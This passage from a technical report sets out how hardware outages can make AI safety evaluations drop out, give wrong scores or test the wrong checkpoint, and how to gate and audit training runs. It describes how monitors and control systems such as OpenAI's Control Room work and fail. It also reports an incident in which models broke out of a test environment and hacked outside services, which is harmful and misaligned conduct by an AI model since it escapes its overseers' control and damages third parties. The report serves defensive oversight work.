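4. The run reaches step 40,120 for the second time. The scheduler finds the mark "launched" in its database and launches nothing.
5. Training continues, with no error message and no test.

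The training state went back to step 40,100, while the scheduler's record stayed at step 40,150. That record prevents the same evaluation from starting twice, which matters because runs often repeat steps. At Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions, failures would come about 558 steps apart, and the run would lose an average of 50 steps each time. It would therefore repeat about 9% of its steps, and roughly one in eleven scheduled evaluations would fall in a repeated stretch.

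Storing the scheduler's record in the checkpoint would fix this example, because the rollback would erase the mark. But an evaluation could still be missed if the hardware is lost between a save and a launch. Suppose the evaluation is due at step 40,200, when the run also saves a checkpoint, and the building burns down just after the save but before the launch. The run resumes at step 40,201, so a scheduler that launches the evaluation only when the step counter equals 40,200 will never launch it.

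### Other ways for a check to drop out

**Checkpoints can be deleted before they are evaluated.** If automatic clean-up keeps only the last three saves, each checkpoint lasts for 100 minutes. After an outage, evaluations may have to wait much longer than that for machines. The clean-up software therefore needs a rule against deleting checkpoints with evaluations outstanding. Only the weights need to be kept, because evaluations don't use the optimizer values. For a model with 405 billion weights, a 16-bit copy takes about 810 gigabytes, a sixth of the full checkpoint.

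**Training takes the evaluation machines.** If a machine fails after a training job has used up its few spares, the whole job has to wait for a replacement, and the nearest healthy machine might be running an evaluation. An engineer under pressure could easily justify moving that machine to the training job, because doing so would get the job's other machines working again. To prevent this, the company can reserve machines for evaluations and deny the training job permission to use them. Reserving 64 GPUs would take up less than 0.1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster.

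**A monitor stops but training continues.** ByteRobust runs its monitoring software alongside training on each machine, so losing a machine stops both. A monitor that runs elsewhere, such as one that reads a model's actions during reinforcement learning, can fail by itself. The training system then receives no alarms, as it would if the monitor were working and had found nothing wrong. Regular signals from the monitor would show that it is still running, but not that it can still detect problems. A stronger test is to periodically send it a known example of bad behaviour and confirm that it raises an alarm.

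**Software can treat a missing result as a pass.** On GitHub, a widely used service for storing and testing code, a job skipped because of a condition in its settings reports its status as "Success". A code change can then be merged even if that job was a required check. The same mistake could occur in an evaluation pipeline with a rule such as "continue if no test has failed", because that condition is also met when no test has run. In tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, a crashed test recorded as zero would look like a good result.

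**The team shortens the test to recover lost time.** Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most full evaluations. If an outage delays the final checkpoint by five business days and the release date stays the same, evaluators lose a quarter of a 20-day testing period. No alarm would reveal this because no software fails. The team can prevent it by counting the testing period from the day evaluators receive the final checkpoint and letting the release date move.

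### Tying the gate to a result

The remedy for all of these failures except the shortened schedule is to open the gate only when there is a signed result for a named checkpoint. A record that someone launched a test, or that no test has failed, should never be enough.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If only the evaluation system has the key, a restart script cannot mark a check as passed by accident. The signed result needs to contain:

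- a fingerprint of the exact weights that the evaluators tested;
- the step number and the branch of the run;
- the name and version of the evaluation;
- the number of planned tasks and the number completed;
- the outcome, and the time at which the evaluation finished.

In the example, when the run reaches step 40,120 for the second time, the gate checks for a signed result. There is none, so the scheduler saves the new weights and launches the evaluation again, preferably at another site. The old "launched" mark can still prevent duplicates, provided the scheduler treats it as void after, say, an hour without any sign of progress from the evaluation.

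The gate also has to check every evaluation due up to the current step, both during training and at each restart. This would catch the missed evaluation at step 40,200, because it would still be listed as overdue when the run resumed at step 40,201. The list has to survive the outage, so at least one copy should be kept outside the training site.

Suppose instead that the first evaluation had been running in another building and finished normally. Its result would refer to the first version of step 40,120, which the run has since replaced. If the training software is deterministic and the hardware healthy, the second version will be identical, the fingerprints will match and the result will still count. The fingerprint must be computed from the weights alone, because the checkpoint file may also contain details such as the save time. Without deterministic training, the weights will differ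 slightly. The team could reasonably accept the earlier result for a check in the middle of the run and record that decision, but a release needs an exact match.

### What it costs to stop, and what it costs to continue

A fail-closed gate stops work when a result is missing, while a fail-open gate lets it continue. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends the first approach for AI agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions: "fail closed when review is unavailable". Delaying a single action by one agent does little harm, but stopping 100,000 GPUs is expensive.

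Suppose an evaluation takes six hours and is due every 5,000 steps, or about every 28 hours. If training stopped each time to wait for the result, the cluster would be idle 18% of the time, and each wait would waste 600,000 GPU-hours. Few companies would accept that much idle time for routine checks.

A human review after every hardware failure would take too much time. At Llama 3's rate of nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day, a 30-minute review after each would take up 16% of the day. At one failure every 18 minutes, each day's failures would need 40 hours of review. Checks at a restart therefore have to be automatic, with people involved only if something is missing.

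Fail-open gates avoid these delays, but the risk of missing a check grows with the number of evaluations. If each evaluation had a 2% chance of being skipped unnoticed, a run with 40 evaluations would have a 55% chance of missing at least one.

A deadline is a good compromise for ordinary pre-training. The run may continue for another 2,500 steps after an evaluation falls due, but training stops if there is still no signed result by then. Those steps take almost 14 hours, which is enough for two full attempts at a six-hour evaluation. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, each attempt on 64 GPUs has about a 0.8% chance of being interrupted. Two independent attempts would both fail about once in 17,500 cases, so hardware faults would almost never cause a missed deadline. The second attempt should run at a different site, because a power cut could end both if they shared a building.

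Under this compromise, training can continue for up to 14 hours beyond an untested point. That seems acceptable while the model only predicts text and nobody uses it. There is a much stronger case for stopping at once in reinforcement learning, where the model acts through tools and could do harm before any release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

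The gate should always fail closed for access by staff or the public. A delayed release costs money, but the cluster can do other work in the meantime. A company may still need a way to override the gate in an emergency. Samwald and colleagues describe a division of responsibility that could be used here, in which the executive who monitors the company's risk management must not also be responsible for research or product development. If only that executive could approve an exception, the people trying to recover lost training time could not waive their own check.

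### How OpenAI halts a job

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a working fail-closed central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output, including reinforcement learning, evaluation and data processing. The system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the process:

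1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If not, it refuses the request.

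The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission system. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate. With 20-second training steps, the delay lasts less than two steps.

If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This prevents a failure of the control system from being treated as permission to continue. But an outage at Control Room would also interrupt safety evaluations along with training, since both need output from the model. Every interrupted evaluation would have to run again, and a scheduler that relied on "launched" marks could miss many of them at once.

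Ordinary pre-training does not require the model to generate output, so blocking output would probably not stop it. A gate on pre-training needs another way to stop the job, such as preventing the next batch from loading.

The system addresses a problem that OpenAI had already faced. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that an alert had not led to the expected stop. A missed evaluation is harder to deal with than an ignored alert because it raises no alert. To use a system like Control Room against missed evaluations, a company would have to connect it to the list of due tests and treat an overdue result as a reason to stop the job.

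OpenAI also controls who can use a model at each stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before the model moves to wider use. At each review, the company can check for missing safety evaluation results, however many times training has restarted.

A model can pass every scheduled test and still be unsafe to use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use that existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited access. After such a change, the gate's list has to include the new evaluations. If an outage forced the team to restore the list from an old backup, the model might pass the gate without them.

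### Releasing the model that the evaluators tested

Even if evaluators test the right checkpoint, the company may release a different one. A rollback can leave two checkpoints with the same step number, as in K2-Horizon's run, and a release script that selects by step number could then pick the wrong one. Comparing the release file's fingerprint with the one in the signed result would prevent this.

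Comparing fingerprints is harder if the company converts the weights before release, for instance to a lower precision that takes less memory, because even a correct conversion changes the fingerprint. The safest approach is to convert first and test the converted model. Otherwise, the team can record the conversion software and settings, repeat the conversion from the tested checkpoint on different machines, and check that the two outputs are identical. Matching outputs show that the released file came from the tested checkpoint, but the lower precision may have changed the model's behaviour, so the team would still have to rerun some of the safety tests.

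A late rollback is harder to handle. Suppose evaluators are 15 business days into a 20-day assessment when engineers discover that a faulty GPU corrupted the final 500 steps of training. Repeating those steps takes less than three hours, but it produces a new model. Restarting the assessment would delay the release by three weeks, so the team would be tempted to treat the two models as equivalent.

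The EU code does not require a company to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It also reduces some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. A newly developed reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. The half-tested model in this example would meet neither of these last two conditions, so it could not serve as a reference model.

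Similar scores on general tests would be a weak reason to skip the rest, as the damaged model in Rubey and colleagues' experiments showed. The team could repeat all the automated safety tests on the new weights, which might take hours or days. It could keep the results of slower work with human participants only where it had a specific reason to think they still applied. If any repeated test gave a clearly different result, the team would have to redo the slower work too.

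## Judging an evaluation that ran on troubled hardware

Even if an evaluation tests the right checkpoint and returns a signed result, the score can be wrong because machines failed while it ran. Hardware trouble usually lowers a score. In a test of general ability, this makes the model look worse than it is, and somebody will probably ask why. In a test for dangerous abilities, it makes the model look safer than it is, and a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to question it.

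Tests of behaviour have the same weakness. A test that counts harmful answers will score an empty answer from a crashed server as harmless.

### Thirty missing tasks

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model solves at least 10% of them. Crashes end 30 tasks early, and the model solves 17 of the 170 that finish. The score depends on what the evaluators do with the other 30:

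| Treatment of the lost tasks | Calculation | Rate | Against a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 17 ÷ 200 | 8.5% | Below |
| Drop them | 17 ÷ 170 | 10% | Exactly on it |
| Assume the model would have solved them all | 47 ÷ 200 | 23.5% | Far above |

In the middle row, a policy that said "more than 10%" would let the model through, while "at least 10%" would not.

The threshold is 20 solved tasks, so the outcome depends on whether the model would have solved at least three of the 30 lost ones. If it solved those at the same 10% rate as the others, the chance of three or more would be 59%. A team that reported 8.5% would then more likely than not be wrong to place the model below the threshold.

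Excluding the lost tasks from the score is fair only if they resemble the finished ones. Random crashes hit long tasks more often than short ones, as they do in reinforcement learning. If the long tasks are also harder, excluding them makes the model look more capable than it is. But if the model's successes take longer than its failures, crashes remove more successes and make it look less capable. It is usually unclear which effect is larger.

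An evaluator can put bounds on the full score without guessing how the lost tasks would have gone. With *n* planned tasks, *s* solved and *m* lost, the full run would have scored between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *m*)/*n*. The gap between these bounds is the share of tasks lost. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. The 23 missing problems leave a gap of 4.6 percentage points, which matters mainly when comparing two models with close scores.

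An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for tasks lost to hardware failure. For 17 successes in 170 finished tasks, a standard 95% interval runs from about 6.3% to 15.4%, but that range covers only chance variation among those tasks.

Losses matter most when a test consists of a few long attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If an outage had destroyed five of those ten attempts at random, there would have been a 1 in 12 chance of losing all three successes, which would have made the model appear unable to complete the attack.

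### What evaluation software does with a lost task

AISI also develops Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, an ordinary software error leaves a log with the status "error". A power failure stops the program before it can write a final status, so the log still reads "started". A script that searched only for "error" to find failed evaluations would miss the interrupted run.

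A power failure can also lose tasks that had finished. According to AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, Inspect normally writes finished tasks to the log in batches of ten, or 100 for some logs on remote storage. A separate buffer on disk holds results not yet written to the log, and Inspect can rebuild the log from it for up to three days after the crash. Those results are lost if a fire destroyed the disk or if the team spent the first week restoring the training run.

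By default, a single error fails the whole evaluation. That is the safe choice, but it can be tiresome in a long test with unreliable tools, so users can set a tolerance. In the example, 15% of tasks crashed. With a tolerance of 10%, the log would end as "error". With a tolerance of 20%, it would end as "success" and report 10%, because Inspect leaves crashed tasks out of the total. (AISI's *Scoring Policy* illustrates this with four tasks: one right, one wrong and two that produced no verdict give an accuracy of 0.5.)

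Another setting makes Inspect score crashed tasks on whatever the model had done so far. Most unfinished tasks would count as failures, so the same run would score about 8.5%. If the user has also switched off the error limit, this log is also marked "success". Two evaluators could therefore report scores on opposite sides of the threshold from the same crashes, with both logs marked "success".

When Inspect recovers a crashed log, by default it marks the interrupted tasks for another attempt. Because some tasks hang every time, users can instead close interrupted tasks as errors. If no other tasks are missing, the log then ends as "success" and the closed tasks don't run again. Another option limits how many tasks users can close this way, so that a large outage isn't recorded as a success. The default is much better for a safety evaluation after a hardware loss.

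Rerunning crashed tasks is usually right, but it can distort the score. Suppose 10% of attempts at a task succeed, 40% fail and 50% crash. Retrying each crashed attempt once raises the success rate to 15%. If a faulty power supply caused the crashes, the model's real rate is 20%, so retrying brings the score closer to the real rate. If the model caused them by filling the machine's memory, its real rate under those limits is 10%, so retrying inflates the score. AISI advises checking afterwards whether retried tasks gave significantly different results from the others.

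Timeouts are harder to spot because Inspect does not treat them as errors. AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that Inspect ends the task and scores it, "nearly always" as incorrect. A machine running at half speed can therefore turn successes into failures without logging an error. Inspect can exclude time spent waiting for the model's server to accept a request, but it still counts the time a slow machine spends running a command. Scoring can also depend on the hardware. AISI's *inspect ai.scorer* notes that Inspect's scorer for mathematical answers treats an answer as incorrect if reading it takes too long. That time limit is sensitive to how busy the host computer is.

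LatticeFlow AI's *Python Scorers*, the documentation of a commercial testing product, instead recommends marking a task as failed to run when the model's server times out, because a zero would bias the result downwards. Both rules make sense in their place, since a model that uses up a fair time limit has failed the task, but one whose server stopped responding has not really been tested. To tell the two cases apart later, evaluators need to save the reason each task ended and how long it took, as Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* suggests.

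### Scores that move without a crash

After an outage, a team may have to run its evaluations on whatever machines are left. If those have less memory, the score can change even when nothing breaks.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from 2026, measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. The engineers kept the model and tasks the same and ran the test with six different limits on computing resources. At the strictest setting, the system killed a task the moment it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources:

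| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No change beyond noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The first tripling kept 3.7% of tasks from crashing but hardly changed the score, because most of those tasks would have failed anyway. Counting crashed tasks as failures would have been about right here, and the upper bound would have been far too high.

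Removing the limit altogether lowered the error rate by another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if the model had solved every task that no longer hit an infrastructure error, more than half of the rise would have come from tasks that had previously failed without one. That part of the difference would not appear in an error log. With more memory, the model could use approaches such as installing large software packages.

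The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but did not measure this. These were coding tests, so the figures don't transfer directly to tests for dangerous abilities. But in many cyber evaluations, an agent also installs and runs tools on a machine, and a shift of 6 points would raise a model's score from 8% to 14%.

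A score of zero can also come from the evaluation's set-up. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 of its tasks, and several that no model had solved became solvable. The largest gains came from fixing mismatched resources, faulty instructions, and problems caused by software that had changed since the task was written.

Some variation in scores has nothing to do with hardware. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. After an outage, a 3-point drop or a normal-looking score from a single run is therefore weak evidence about whether the new machines are at fault.

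### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic provides the best-documented case of infrastructure making a model worse without the developer's evaluations catching the problem. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's own account, describes three bugs in the systems that ran Claude for users, which intermittently degraded its answers between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the effects: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

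One of the bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to a company notice that Willison (2025) quotes. It affected few requests at first and more from 29 August. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The symptoms differed between models and hardware platforms, which made the cause hard to trace, and it emerged only after numerous user reports.

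In a passage quoted by Winsome Marketing, Anthropic admitted it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It promised tests that clearly distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

These were software and configuration faults, and no account links them to lost hardware or to a wrong safety result. They matter for safety evaluations because evaluators often test models through the same kind of serving system. An agent may make dozens of requests in one task. If 16% of requests were degraded at random, 97% of tasks with 20 requests would include at least one degraded response. If each task stayed on one server, only about 16% of tasks would be affected, but those would be affected from start to finish. In either case, the weights would have the right fingerprint and the log would show no errors.

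### A test that disclosed its own faults

AISI's December 2026 test of OpenAI's models is a good example of how to report such problems. The models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that both models succeeded "in every completed run", while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

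*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra finished only 11 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last one. Counting the lost run first as a failure and then as a success gives GPT-6 Astra bounds of 11 ÷ 12 (92%) and 12 ÷ 12 (100%). The conclusion is the same at either bound, and reporting both lets readers check this.

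The set-up error, by contrast, made the test easier. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the models make their connections look like they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the test does not show that they could have completed the attack from the intended starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the error alone did not make the network easy to break into.

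AISI also disclosed that it had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and that nobody was defending the network during the attack. It added that better tools, larger budgets or human help could improve the models' results. These details let a reader judge whether each condition might have raised or lowered the score.

### Accepting or rejecting the result

Evaluators can settle most of these problems with a short procedure, as long as they fix its limits before anyone sees the score.

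1. **Check the completion rate.** Compare the number of planned tasks with the number that ran to a proper end. The log's status is not enough, since "success" can include crashed tasks.
2. **Read the error log and the timings.** Give every missing task a cause. Treat timeouts as missing too if they happened on a machine that was slow or faulty. If ten of the 153 failures in the example were timeouts of this kind, 40 tasks would be missing, and the upper bound would rise from 23.5% to 28.5%.
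3. **Repeat on other machines.** Rerun all the missing tasks and a sample of the finished ones, with the same memory and time limits. This can also expose a chip that gives wrong answers silently. Include some harmless tasks that the model almost always solves, and run them on every machine.
4. **Calculate the bounds again.** Accept a reassuring result only if the upper bound is below the threshold. If the lower bound has reached it, the model has crossed the threshold, unless a set-up error made the test easier. Anything in between means more reruns.

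Step 3 includes easy tasks because broken machines are difficult to detect with hard ones. If eight healthy machines each ran 25 tasks with a 10% success rate, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them solved nothing. Sudden failure on tasks the model normally solves is much stronger evidence of a fault.

In the 200-task example, even if the model failed every rerun, the evaluators would have to rerun at least 28 of the 30 lost tasks to bring the upper bound below 10%. Three successes in the reruns would put the model at the threshold, however many tasks were still missing. If each task takes an hour, rerunning all 30 takes 30 machine-hours, far less than training the model.

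## Auditing a run after hardware loss

Rerunning crashed tasks can settle whether one evaluation result is sound, but it can't show that the team skipped a different evaluation or resumed training from the wrong checkpoint three weeks earlier. An auditor has to go through the history of the whole run to find problems like these. The auditor may come from another team in the company or from outside. By the time the audit starts, the relevant machines may have burned or gone back to the manufacturer, so most of the evidence will be what the company recorded during the run.

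### The run record

The run record is a log with an entry for every event that changed the run or tested it:

- Each checkpoint entry gives the step number, the branch, a fingerprint of the contents and the fingerprint of the checkpoint before it.
- Each restart entry gives the cause, the checkpoint loaded, the machines removed and added, the code version, the position in the data and a fingerprint of the data files on the cluster.
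- Each evaluation entry gives the step at which the test fell due, the time it started and the signed result.

The data files need their own fingerprint because the code version alone can mislead, as it would have in Marin's run.

A hash function computes the fingerprints, so nobody can practically find different data that gives the same one. To link the entries, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

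*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

If someone altered entry 500 in the log, its fingerprint would change, and so would every fingerprint after it. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) applies these hash links to hardware benchmarks. The links alone don't stop a company from rewriting the whole chain, so the company should also give the newest fingerprint to an outside party, perhaps every hour. The 32-byte fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but the outside party can later check that the company's log still produces the same fingerprint.

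The record of a training run has to survive whatever destroys the cluster. The simplest way to ensure this is to send each entry to a second site as soon as the event it describes happens. Even at a kilobyte per training step, a run of 100,000 steps would produce only 100 megabytes.

Fingerprinting the weights takes more work. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 48 H100s so that anyone could audit it. The software fingerprinted the training state after every step, which took about 6 seconds of each 28-second step because the data first had to move from the GPUs to their host computers. Fingerprinting only once every 100 steps would have slowed the run by about 0.3%. The developers expect to remove nearly all of the delay by computing fingerprints on the GPUs.

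### Matching evaluations to results

The first audit test starts from the evaluation plan that the company wrote before the run. The auditor works out which evaluations fell due and looks for a signed result for each. In the invented case of the evaluation at step 40,120, where a fire destroyed the building ten minutes after launch, the record would contain these entries:

| Event | Branch | Step | Other details |
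|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint saved | A | 40,100 | Fingerprint of the training state |
| Evaluation launched | A | 40,120 | Fingerprint of the copied weights, version of the test |
| Run stopped | A | 40,150 | Cause: fire |
| Run restarted | B | 40,100 | New machines, code version, data position |
| Checkpoint saved | B | 40,200 | Fingerprint, link to the checkpoint from step 40,100 |

An auditor who searched the log for "evaluation" and "40,120" would find the launch and might move on. Searching for the signed result would show that none exists, even though branch B passed step 40,120.

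This test catches evaluations that the team skipped, interrupted or ran on a discarded version of the model. It also takes little work, since the auditor of a run with 40 scheduled evaluations has only 40 results to find.

Matching full evaluations against the plan works less well when an outage stopped a quick benchmark that could have triggered one. No full evaluation became due, so the auditor has to match the quick benchmarks too. The test fails completely if the plan is vague or if a wrong score has a valid signature. The auditor can find such a score only by checking completion rates and error logs.

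### Reconciling chip-hours with steps

For the second test, the auditor compares the chip-hours the cluster used with the steps in the run record. The chip-hour count should come from a source outside the training team, such as a cloud provider's bill or an electricity meter.

OPEN-1B's published figures are detailed enough to try this. The run processed 400 billion tokens in three phases with different batch sizes:

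| Phase | Steps | Seconds per step | GPU-hours on 48 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1,272 | about 21.6 | 366 |
| Main | 75,446 | 28.0 | 28,167 |
| Late | 4,239 | 47.1 | 2,662 |
| Total | 80,957 | | 31,195 |

(Donaghy and colleagues give median step times for the last two phases. The warm-up time is an estimate from its smaller batches.)

The cluster trained for 27.8 days, or 32,026 GPU-hours, which is 831 more than the table accounts for. The run restarted six times, and because it saved every 100 steps, repeated work explains at most 224 of those hours. Rounding in the published figures could explain about another 100. Most of the rest probably came from slow steps, which a median does not reflect. The whole project took 29.5 days, so another 1,958 GPU-hours went to failures and other engineering problems.

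The gap of 2.6%, or 831 GPU-hours, is small and doesn't look suspicious, but it would have been enough for about 2,200 more training steps, and this test can't rule them out. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs running for two months, the same percentage would be 3.7 million GPU-hours, over 100 times what OPEN-1B used in total. To narrow the gap, an auditor needs the time each step took instead of a median.

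The comparison can reveal long stretches of unrecorded training, restarts missing from the log, and steps that the company recorded but never computed. It cannot reveal a missed evaluation, because an evaluation uses too little compute to be noticeable. A six-hour test on 64 GPUs takes 384 GPU-hours, which a 100,000-GPU cluster uses in 14 seconds.

### Replaying a sample of the run

In the third test, the auditor reruns the training between two consecutive checkpoints and compares the result with the saved copy of the later one. A difference means that something in that stretch did not happen as recorded. The cause might be a faulty chip, the wrong training text, an undeclared code change or a botched restart.

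Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches of 100 steps, and something went wrong in ten of them. If the auditor picks *n* stretches at random, the chance of missing all ten is

(1,000 − *n*)/1,000 × (999 − *n*)/999 × … × (991 − *n*)/991.

This falls just below 5% when *n* reaches 258, so an auditor needs about 260 stretches for a 95% chance of hitting at least one bad one. The number depends heavily on how widespread the trouble is:

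| Bad stretches out of 1,000 | Stretches to replay for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 100 | 29 |

Replaying 258 stretches repeats a quarter of the training. For a two-month run, this would occupy the whole cluster for another 15 days, which few companies would pay for. Random sampling is practical for finding widespread problems, but not for finding a single bad stretch.

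After a hardware loss, the auditor has a good idea which parts of the run to check. The auditor should replay the first stretch of training after each large outage, any stretches that ran on machines later found to be faulty, and the last few stretches before release. A small random sample can cover the rest.

Ordinary restarts also repeat some steps, which provides a partial replay without extra computation. If the software stored a fingerprint after each step, an auditor could compare the fingerprints from both passes without using any GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues checked their own restarts this way. The comparison would miss an error that a chip made both times.

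An exact replay also can't detect trouble that was already in the starting checkpoint, or harmful text that the company openly listed in its data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If those points were all in one stretch, a sample of 258 stretches would have a 26% chance of including it.

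For this reason, OPEN-1B's developers want members of the public to share the work of checking every training step. They released the data, the code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Judging by the throughput they report for a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a step from the main phase, a day for 100 steps, and 2.4 years for the whole run. About 800 volunteers with one H100 each could finish in a day or two. This wouldn't work for a frontier model, because its developer keeps the weights and data secret and its training state fills dozens of GPUs.

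### Why the auditor should choose the sample last

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed replay as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. The developer keeps a transcript with the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, a verifier replays the largest weight updates and accepts them if they end within a distance δ of the stored weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) sets out the condition for choosing δ:

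error when replaying an honest run < δ ≪ distance between two separately trained models.

A cheat can exploit both parts of this procedure. Anyone who knows that the verifier replays only the largest updates can compute those honestly and invent the others. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes an attack that exploits the tolerance by making up checkpoints and then adjusting the training examples until a replay produces results close enough to them.

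A fixed tolerance is especially weak when the steps are small. If the tolerance δ is 0.1 and the weights moved by only 0.05 during a stretch, a replay that left them unchanged would pass. Later methods therefore divide the replay error by the distance the weights moved, which in this example gives an error of 100%.

*SciCheck* (2026) prevents the developer from predicting which stretches of training the verifier will replay. At the end of each epoch, the developer commits to all the checkpoints by publishing one fingerprint. A random number generated after that, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public ledger, determines the stretches. The developer can then delete the checkpoints that aren't needed to replay them.

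The published fingerprint is the top of a Merkle tree. Software fingerprints each item, then fingerprints each pair of fingerprints, and repeats this until only one is left. To prove that a checkpoint was among 1,000 items, the developer needs to show only about ten intermediate fingerprints.

Deleting unchosen stretches would save storage. For the model with 405 billion weights, whose checkpoints take 4.9 terabytes each, keeping all 1,000 would fill 4.9 petabytes, while keeping only the starting checkpoints for 258 chosen stretches would fill about 1.3 petabytes. Language models often go through their data only about once, so the draw would have to take place more often, perhaps every 10,000 steps. The developer could also space the checkpoints further apart. *OVIG* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since wider spacing means less evidence to store but a less precise check.

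*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) addresses what a model trained on rather than who trained it. Because replaying training takes a lot of compute, the paper proposes lighter checks for the whole run and replay only for suspicious stretches. Some checks look for odd jumps in the loss or in the distance between checkpoints. Another relies on memorisation: a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, so a checkpoint that shows no such advantage on its latest reported batches may not have trained on them. After an outage, this check could help reveal that the run resumed at the wrong position in the data, an error that hardly shows in the training loss.

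These schemes assume that the developer may be lying. After an outage, an honest mistake is much more likely, and even a predictable sample would find many of those. But choosing the sample at random after the commitment adds almost no work, and it makes the audit useful even if someone is hiding something.

### Allowing for rounding

Another objection to replay is that healthy machines can round differently, so an honest replay may not match the stored checkpoint.

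The deterministic settings that Zheng and colleagues use at ByteDance avoid this with almost no slowdown, whereas training OPEN-1B was over five times slower than ordinary training. Donaghy and colleagues wanted OPEN-1B to produce identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors, while ByteDance needs them only from GPUs of the same kind.

Chips differ in many small ways in how they do arithmetic. Some compute *a* × *b* + *c* and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. OPEN-1B's software settles these differences by always rounding twice and always replacing extremely small numbers with zero. It also computes every random number directly from the seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how the chips share the work.

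On six servers, standard software processed 1.136 million tokens per second, 5.2 times as many as the reproducible version's 217,500. With a fingerprint at every step, as in the actual run, the reproducible version processed only 169,400 tokens per second, which made standard software 6.7 times as fast. The developers also used 8-bit arithmetic to save time, and the final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit run on the same data.

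The order of OPEN-1B's training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so a run that loses hardware can continue on a smaller cluster without skipping or repeating any text.

Other researchers have looked for cheaper ways to compare different chips:

- **Rounding away the difference.** *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues that rounds intermediate results so that small differences can't build up. If two chips compute 0.43271 and 0.43273, both round to 0.433. Values such as 0.43249 and 0.43251 still round to different numbers, so the trainer also logs its rounding decisions and the auditor follows them.
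- **Imitating the original chip.** *Hawkeye* itself tries to reproduce the GPU's rounding, which is difficult because NVIDIA does not fully specify how its matrix units round and add.
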